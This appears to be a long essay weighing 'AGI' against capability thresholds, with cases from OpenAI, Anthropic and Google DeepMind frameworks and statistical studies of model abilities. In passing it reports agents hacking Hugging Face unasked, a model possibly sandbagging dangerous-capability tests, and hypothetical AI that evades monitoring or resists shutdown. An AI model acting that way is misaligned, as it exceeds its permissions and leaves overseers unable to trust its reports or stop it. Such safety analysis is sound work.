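OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology make much the same distinction, between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called "critical capability levels", are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. They cover weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation, meaning the power to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior when the stakes are high.

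OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working code to exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but memorization may have helped. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw from memory. Better evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. It built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which Astra produced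 in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest problems in finding and exploiting flaws, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system also don't obviously count as "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these points to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one.

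### The same model in the same week

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Without waiting to be certain, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

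On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Under ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

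Brockman made his AGI announcement two days later, and Huang made his that weekend. OpenAI did not restrict anyone's access to Astra or add safeguards because of either statement.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had attached duties only to "Critical" and had another reason to be careful, since its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. That incident, not the rating, led it to pause some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI might have restricted Astra's hacking even without a framework. Still, it took the August measures within a day of its finding about Astra and described them as a response to that finding.

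If OpenAI wanted to attach duties to AGI as well, it would first have to decide which ones. The safety team would know roughly what to restrict and whom to worry about if it found that Astra can break into a browser, but not if it found that Astra matches people at most mental work. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. If a single AGI label triggered the strictest safeguards in all three areas, biologists would lose useful help for no good reason, and if it triggered milder ones, hackers would get too much help.

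The Critical rating also covers more than misuse by people. OpenAI's safeguards have to deal with harmful hacking that nobody asked for, as happened with Hugging Face. A threshold can therefore apply to a model that acts against its developer's wishes, a danger people often have in mind when they talk about AGI.

### What an assessor would gain

Replacing AGI with capability thresholds most improves the rules for when to take safety measures. The people applying the thresholds know what to test, can act before anyone is harmed, and have a specific response for each level.

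Capability thresholds also let forecasters make predictions that can be checked. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by about April 2027 models will be able to do tasks that take a person four working weeks, and METR can test whether they do. Nobody knows, though, how much danger a four-week horizon would bring. Anthropic's research threshold is much closer to something worth worrying about, but forecasts about it are harder to score because someone has to judge what caused the acceleration.

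Thresholds also describe threats more precisely, by stating who might cause the harm and what stops them now. Critics can then correct the details. A biologist who thinks obtaining materials is a bigger obstacle than laboratory skill can argue that OpenAI is testing for the wrong thing. The claim that "AGI could be catastrophic" is difficult to correct in this way. But a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought to include. None of the thresholds described here covers machines that replace people in nearly every role, which is what Gubrud feared. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, but it is limited to research.

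Capability thresholds aren't meant to inform the public. OpenAI says it created its framework to spot progress and plan its own response. Some of the descriptions would still make good public warnings. A warning that a model can break into well-protected computers without human guidance is easy to understand and more informative than "AGI has arrived". The labels are less helpful, since few readers could guess that "High" is the lower of OpenAI's two levels. Even a voter who understood all three of Astra's ratings wouldn't learn from them how close machines are to doing most of the work people do.

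## The case for using AGI in general talk and thresholds in decisions

People working on AI safety could use whichever concept suits each purpose, whether that is forecasting, describing threats, triggering action or informing the public. Some people would keep the word AGI for general conversation about where AI is heading, and use capability thresholds wherever somebody has to act. Similarly, a town that stores chlorine can warn its residents about a toxic gas while setting its alarm in parts per million.

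A philosophical argument supports dividing the work this way. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers suggests that we ask what roles we want X to play, and then look for whatever can play each one, instead of asking "What is X?" He expects that for most contested terms, different things will play different roles best. Once we know which thing plays which role, it matters little which of them keeps the name.

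### The Bay Area from a distance

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. "The Bay Area" is a clear destination for travellers leaving Los Angeles, but it is too vague once they arrive, because they may want San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. Growing dispute about AGI may therefore show that AI is getting close to it, rather than that the concept never made sense. An earlier LessWrong forum post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, makes the same comparison with a holiday in New York, where the travellers eventually have to decide which Broadway theatre and which seats they meant.

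One reader of that post replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, and that doesn't show it is near. This is a fair reply if the disagreement is about definitions. The people at the first AGI workshop in 2006 had no agreed definition, and they were nowhere near building anything that would meet one. But in 2026 people often argue about whether a particular system qualifies. That argument only arises when a system meets some people's definitions and fails other people's, so it is some evidence that AGI is near. Testing the system would give stronger evidence, and companies that want to announce AGI can also provoke the argument.

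The comparison also assumes that everyone in the car is going to the same place. Suppose they leave Los Angeles with one passenger going to San Francisco and another to Seattle. Both agree on "north" for the first six hours. They start to disagree only in San Francisco, about a third of the way to Seattle. Definitions of AGI can be this far apart. Language models reached "Emerging AGI" by 2024, but one definition discussed in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* requires that you would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job. Todd judged that the models of early 2026 clearly didn't meet it.

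Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, it may meet some definitions long before others. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and writes that the term was helpful when the alternative was a program that filtered spam. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so two people who hear "AGI" may think of entirely different machines.

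Toner's picture is almost the same as Irving's, but Toner concludes that it is time to drop the term. Irving's comparison explains how a vague concept could be useful for twenty years, but it offers less support for using the concept after arriving. Perhaps the best defence of continuing to use it is that not everyone has arrived. A legislator who thinks of AI as something that drafts emails is still in Los Angeles, and "AGI" may point that person in a useful direction.

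### Taking the word out

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by forbidding the disputed word, which can show what such a conversation is about. He illustrates verbal disputes with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

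Not every dispute ends so neatly, and often nobody can define the word well enough to separate its senses. Chalmers's method avoids the need for definitions. The two sides stop using the word and its synonyms, and look for another sentence that they still disagree about and that forms part of the original dispute. If they find one, at least part of the dispute is about the world. If they can't, it was probably only about the word. (There are exceptions for a few very basic terms, perhaps including "good", where the language may have no other way to express the disagreement.)

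Suppose Ana says "AGI will arrive by 2030 and is dangerous", and Ben says that this is wrong. They give up "AGI", "human-level AI" and "general intelligence". They also have to give up "dangerous", which could refer to terrorists, unemployment or machines that nobody can control. Ana might then make three claims:

- By the end of 2030, AI will be able to do the work that earned over half of the world's wages in 2025, without help and at a similar cost.
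- By the end of 2030, an AI company will have developed a leading model without any human researchers.
- By the end of 2035, an AI system will have kept running for at least a week after its developer tried to shut it down.

People could check all of these, though the first would take expensive trials across many jobs. Two of them also correspond to disagreements among people who work on AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful tasks as one question that divides them. They think that how likely AI agents are to escape human control is arguably one of the root differences between researchers who worry about catastrophe and those who focus on present harms.

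Ben might accept the claim about research and reject the other two. If Ana used "AGI" to mean AI that can do research and Ben used it to mean AI that can do most paid work, they never disagreed about what research would look like in 2030. They do disagree about whether developers will be able to shut down their systems, and no definition of AGI would settle that.

Ana's original sentence suggested that the danger comes *from* the arrival of AGI, and the new version leaves this out. To restore it, Ana would have to add that systems able to do most paid work are more likely to resist being shut down. That claim needs its own evidence, and the word "AGI" made the claim easy to overlook.

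Chalmers did something similar with a famous argument about AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at designing machines, so it would design a still more intelligent one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". A critic can object that there is no single thing called intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore restates the argument with two abilities. One, G, could be programming, provided that a better programmer is also proportionately better at creating programmers. The other, H, is anything we care about, such as the ability to make weapons, that rises when G rises far enough. If each generation can build a successor whose G is at least δ times its own, and nothing stops it from doing so, then after n generations:

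Gₙ ≥ δⁿ × G₀

Here G₀ is the human level and δ is greater than 1. If each generation is twice as good as the last, G passes a hundred times the human level after seven generations, and if each is 10% better, it does so after 49. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, G never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. The argument now depends on whether the gains stay large enough and whether H rises with G, and researchers can investigate both without deciding what intelligence is.

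### Concepts in between

Long lists of precise claims are tiring, and people who plan for the future of AI still want a short name for what they are planning for. Some have invented names that are more specific than "AGI" but much broader than a threshold.

The best known is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how much AI could matter. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether a machine resembled a human mind. Ajeya Cotra later used the same concept in a long forecast. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be transformative even if it lacked many ordinary human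 abilities, so someone watching only for AGI might miss it.

LessWrong's *Transformative AI* contrasts effects with capabilities, but Karnofsky's more detailed definition uses both. AI qualifies if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. It also qualifies if it could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of wages in 2016. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons qualifies too, if it becomes the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky admits that this definition is "far from precise", and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it's far from obvious what such a transition would be.

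Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes him as finding AGI an imprecise term with "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he argues that discussion of the risks should start by being precise about the level of AI. He summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By his definition, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a person can, and works alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

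Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners takes some interpreting, since there is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics. But his definition separates things that "AGI" combines. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser, to whom a model's speed and number of copies would matter a great deal, and both are facts about how a company runs the model. Amodei sorts the dangers into five kinds: AI with hostile goals, people using it for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. The policy of his company, Anthropic, ties safeguards to thresholds.

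Cotra now tries to avoid the term "AGI". In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population" instead. This means a set of AI systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. This threshold bears directly on the threat of AI killing everyone, because AI systems that did so before reaching it would soon stop running too. But Cotra warns against waiting for it before adopting safety measures, since AI might take control while it still depends on people for physical work.

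A good event to forecast can therefore be a terrible alarm, and even good events to forecast are hard to find. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* compares the candidates and points out that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers would come after the developments that deserve attention. The day when people can no longer reduce the risk much would be more relevant, but they might lose that ability gradually, so there may be no particular day to forecast.

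One way to share out the work would be this:

| Term | Suitable for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Telling newcomers roughly where AI may be heading | Contracts, alarms and forecasts, unless they define it |
| Transformative AI | Deciding how much attention AI deserves | Alarms, because people may recognize the effects too late |
| Powerful AI | Describing dangers that involve many skilled copies | Alarms about dangers that need only one skill |
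| Self-sufficient AI population | Forecasting whether AI could do without people | Alarms, because control could fail earlier |
| Capability thresholds | Alarms | Telling the public how far AI has come overall |

### How Google DeepMind combines them

Google DeepMind's main paper on AGI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses both the term AGI and a capability threshold. It covers "Exceptional AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues called "Virtuoso", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across many kinds of mental work. Choosing this level helps the researchers decide what to plan for. They include AI that acts by itself, learns new concepts and contributes to some kinds of self-improvement, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later.

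They don't organize the work around that level, however. They sort harms by what causes them, because different causes need different remedies:

- *Misuse*: a person tells the AI to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station.
- *Misalignment*: the AI does something that it knows its developer didn't want.
- *Mistakes*: the AI does harm without knowing it, for instance by overloading a power line that needs repair.
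- *Structural risks*: harm comes from many people, organizations or AI systems interacting, and no single one of them could have prevented it by acting differently.

Shah and colleagues point out that these categories apply to AI in general, not only to AGI. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, they use capability thresholds and forecast when models will reach each one so that safeguards can be ready. With these thresholds, nobody has to decide whether a model is an Exceptional AGI before restricting who can use it.

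The label is useful here because it refers to a stated level, the 99th percentile, but the researchers could have called that level anything. Without a stated level, they couldn't say which problems to postpone, and they might rely on human supervisors who could check today's models but not much more capable ones.

### When the loose sense leaks

The main objection to having two vocabularies is that people won't keep them apart. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* describes how this could happen with a word like "sentience". Even if somebody gives the word a reasonable new scientific definition, most people will never hear of it. When the media report that an AI has met the definition, perhaps by recognizing itself in a mirror, people will think it is sentient in the ordinary sense. A company that met a strict definition of AGI could mislead people in the same way.

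Speakers can also benefit from the confusion. At the Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". No test could disprove that. But Siegler predicted the same day that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI could get the excitement of a definite claim and, if anyone asked for proof, defend only the vague one.

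Vagueness can also help a company avoid a question. In August 2025, CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, and he replied that the term wasn't useful. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human-level AI is not a super useful term* (2025) reports that he gave two reasons. Companies define AGI differently, and a definition based on the world's work has to account for changes in that work. Those are good objections, but CNBC could have asked about a specific kind of work instead.

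Defenders of using two vocabularies can reply that any exciting label will drift from its definition, so a replacement for "AGI" would probably have the same problem. Luke Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, partly because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He had to chart six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history to show that the original industrial revolution changed them more than the Black Death or the world wars did.

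Toner's first Substack post suggests a partial remedy, which is to use vague terms that sound vague. Toner prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it sounds vaguer and so invites people to ask what it means. An acronym sounds like something experts have already defined.

A stronger safeguard is to keep the term "AGI" out of any document that creates duties. Chalmers points out that people can't set aside a question about what a word means when a law, contract or promise depends on the answer. For example, if a contract requires a payment when a company achieves AGI, somebody has to decide what counts as AGI. The contract could tie the payment to a specific test instead, so that a misleading headline can't change what anyone owes.

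But this doesn't protect legislators, who decide which thresholds to put into law and may never read a safety report. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly change its attitude to the act, however carefully philosophers distinguish the word's senses. "AGI" has some of the same effect on legislators. Someone who tells them that AGI is coming can also say what the machines will be able to do and by when, as Ana did for Ben, and legislators can ask for this if the speaker leaves it out.

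## Whether generality itself adds to the danger

A list of what AI will be able to do, and by when, is enough for a legislator if all the danger comes from the individual abilities on it. But if the range of a system's abilities adds to the danger, even a careful list will leave that out, and a concept of general ability is worth keeping.

A system's breadth of ability could cause harm by making possible what no single ability would. Or it could only predict harm without causing it, because systems that do well on most tasks also tend to do well on the dangerous ones. An assessor could use either connection, but the two require different evidence.

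### How breadth could cause harm

Serious harm usually takes several skills. Someone who wants to rob a bank by computer has to get past its security, move the money without setting off an alarm, and perhaps reassure an employee who notices. A system that can only hack could do only the first step. A general system might manage the whole robbery while being only fairly good at each part, and an assessor who tested the skills separately might find none of them worrying. Assessors also can't test every combination, because the number grows too quickly. Ten skills make 120 sets of three, and 20 skills make 1,140.

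A general system can also get round a skill it lacks. If it can't break into a laboratory's network, it might persuade a technician to reveal a password. Suppose there are m separate ways to reach a harmful goal, and the system has a chance p of succeeding at each. Its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If p, the chance that any one method works, is 10%, a system that can try ten methods succeeds 65% of the time. It is broader than a system that can try only one, but no better at any one of them. Astra did something similar on a small scale when it couldn't exploit the flaw its testers gave it and used another from memory.

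The formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that each way succeeds or fails independently of the others, whereas disconnecting a system from the internet would block most of them at once. Substitution also has limits. Majumdar proves that a system with finite resources can transfer what it has learned only so far, since the old and new tasks must have something in common. For example, skill at persuasion doesn't help a system grow a virus, though it might help the system find someone who can.

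People who prefer a list of specific abilities can reply that harm always depends on particular abilities, along with access and intentions. An assessor can test whether a system could carry out a whole crime, such as a bank robbery, instead of testing each step separately. OpenAI's Critical level for biology already includes completing the whole engineering process without human involvement. A narrow program that could only design lethal viruses might also contribute to far more deaths than a general chatbot that is mediocre at everything.

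But the virus program needs people to do the rest. Somebody has to obtain the materials, grow the virus, release it and avoid the police. The plan still requires breadth, and the people supply it. Generality in the machine therefore adds least when the user is a state laboratory with its own experts, and most when the user is a novice or when the AI acts without any human help. (A narrow program that controlled missiles could kill millions by itself, but only because the people who installed it had done all the other work.)

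Breadth seems to cause some danger by reducing the number of skilled people a harmful plan needs. A list of thresholds could account for this by stating how much of each plan a system can carry out alone, but it would cover only the plans somebody had thought of.

### Do abilities rise together?

Breadth can predict danger only if models that are good at ordinary tasks are usually good at dangerous ones too. To find out how closely the abilities of AI models go together, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology called factor analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They then look for one hidden number per model, called a factor, that comes as close as possible to reproducing all the scores:

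score = loading × factor + remainder

Each test has a loading, which is how strongly its scores follow the factor. When all the tests are on a common scale, a loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation between models on that test. The average of the squared loadings is the factor's share of the variation across all the tests. If the variation left over still shows a pattern, researchers add a second factor.

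In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied this method to 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Both figures are higher than in people, for whom the average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.5 and a single factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

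The choice of tests probably inflated the result. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability. Their three knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated with one another at 0.98 or higher. They expected four separate groups of abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. Because the range of tests was narrow, they named the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the term AGI.

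Later studies have found much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI puts models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index, which can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

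Researchers don't always find just one factor. The earlier study *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller component that was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The component is too small to affect overall rankings much, but it could matter a lot to an assessor, since a model that can act for itself needs less human help to do harm.

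### What the common factor might be

AI models' scores on different tasks could have a common factor because the models learn from much the same text, by much the same methods, but differ enormously in size and amount of training. Age has a similar effect in a primary school, where the children with the biggest feet tend to be the best readers because they are older. A factor analysis of their foot size, height and reading would find a strong common factor that was mostly age. Epoch AI warns that some of its correlations are high because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

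In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the common factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size (the number of adjustable values inside it). Kearns examined 19 language and reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Size could explain just under half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, a moderate drop that left most of the correlation in place.

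Kearns also built a statistical model that included size and rescaled the scores. This model had two large factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The rescaling produced this split, since Kearns got almost the same result, 41% and 37%, after rescaling the scores and leaving size out. The split therefore doesn't show that one general ability was an illusion created by size. The number of factors evidently depends a good deal on how researchers treat the scores.

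Model size is also only part of scale. A small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less, so differences in training may still explain some of the remaining correlation.

A forecaster may not care whether the factor is a real ability or just scale. Shoe size predicts fairly well which children can read, but bigger shoes won't improve a child's reading. The correlation between a model's abilities can also fail when developers change one ability without changing the rest. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers used a method called unlearning to lower a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving its general abilities. The lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone. Somebody could presumably also train a modest model to be unusually good at one dangerous task. An overall score is therefore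 better evidence about models that companies build in the usual way than about ones that someone has deliberately altered.

### Uneven abilities

GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage are compatible with a common factor. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% in vision. The correlation is perfect, yet every model is much worse at vision than at mathematics. Factor analysis shows whether the models that do better than others on one test also do better on other tests, which can be true even if no model is good at everything.

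The common factor can also miss a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 scored zero for memory storage too. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variation for a factor to explain, so the test drops out of the analysis. But a shared weakness may currently prevent some harmful plan from working. An assessor who relied on the common factor would overlook this safeguard and might not notice when it disappeared.

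Dangerous abilities don't always improve together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is better at hacking than the first Astra and has reached the High threshold for self-improvement, which the first Astra had not. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it did slightly worse than the first Astra on the tests for the High threshold in biology. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case its abilities are more even than the scores suggest. If the scores are accurate, the rise in its overall ability would have been a poor guide to how its ability in biology changed.

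### From general scores to dangerous ones

A good general measure should help predict how well a model will do on a new task. Kearns tested this by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how it related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was about 1.2, compared with 3.6 for predictions based on size alone. This is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning about the next model. But the method needs some models' scores on the new task, so it only works for tasks that someone has already thought to test. The tasks in this study were also puzzles, such as keeping track of shuffled objects.

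Evidence about dangerous tasks is thinner. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models by their hazardous knowledge, by how well they resisted harmful requests, and by how severe the harm would be when they did respond. The correlation between knowledge and severity was 0.47. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the true relationship could be strong or close to zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns that scores on written or simulated tasks may not predict what happens in a laboratory, so even a good written test may be weak evidence about a real attack.

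Overall ability is a much worse guide to how a model will behave than to what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' ratings on LMArena, a popular measure of general language ability, with how safely they behaved in tasks involving biology, chemistry, hacking and spreading copies of themselves. The correlation was about 0.10, so general ability accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in safety. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biology. The paper also suggests that a model's knowledge of hazardous biology may be unrelated to how often it refuses to help.

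These results support using a general score to decide which models need closer testing. A new model that scores far above its predecessors on ordinary tests has probably improved at some dangerous tasks too, and an assessor should test for this before assuming otherwise. The general score can't show which dangerous tasks the model has improved at, or whether it will refuse to do them.

### A limit based on a general measure

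On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a general measure of ability, together with other measurements, to decide when AI companies should hold back. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

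Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely words. Lower is better. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call "loss". (In practice, models predict tokens, which can be words or parts of words.)

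Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a plausible measure of intelligence because predicting text draws on almost every kind of knowledge. Guessing the next word of a chemistry paper takes some chemistry, and guessing the name at the end of a detective story takes some idea of who did it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI just make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would slow progress on dangerous abilities that nobody has listed, which a list of thresholds can't do.

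Perplexity has no built-in human baseline, however, so it can't show by itself how far a model exceeds people. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

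The most serious problem with limiting loss is that companies measure it after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. The measurement therefore leaves out everything the model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it is rewarded for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

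Perplexity can fail to reflect large improvements in AI models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test rose from 27% to 57%. Perplexity has improved quickly since then, so a limit on it might have more effect now. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly available models with the same perplexity have still improved about half as fast as the best openly available models. On that estimate, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

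Kaplan's next objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any word containing one, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

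Kaplan also fears that limiting only the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to cause unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. If reinforcement learning does carry this greater risk, two models with the same overall ability can pose different dangers because of how they acquired it, and a limit on one general measure could steer companies towards the more dangerous models.

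Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because slower progress would leave more time for safety work, but they think other ways of slowing down would be better. Companies would keep finding more efficient training methods under the limit, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once to catch up. Reinforcement learning might also be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

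Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would pick up a model like o3, whose gains don't show in its loss. Testing for evasion could pick up a model with unremarkable overall capability that had become good at hiding what it was doing.

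## Whether thresholds are firmer than AGI

Anthropic already uses one of the measures Kaplan wants to add, how much AI is speeding up AI research, to define one of its capability thresholds. It added that threshold in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. The threshold's history is a good test of whether thresholds avoid the faults people find in the concept of AGI, because models are now close enough to it for the wording to matter.

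### Five versions of one threshold

| Date | What would cross the threshold | Why Anthropic wrote or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress might outrun the company's ability to test for new risks |
| March 2025 | Lower level: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Upper level: a "dramatic acceleration" in progress | The two levels call for different safeguards |
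| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, but clearly of AI's capabilities and not of researchers' productivity | Readers noticed that the wording allowed both |
| July 2026 | Replacing all the research staff, or a doubling of the overall pace of progress | People asked what would happen if the pace stayed constant |

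The lower level of 2025 is harder to check than it sounds, even though anyone can picture a new recruit working from home. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to conclude that a model couldn't do the recruit's job if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, somebody has to judge whether it could do all of a junior researcher's work, including the parts that nobody has turned into a test. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

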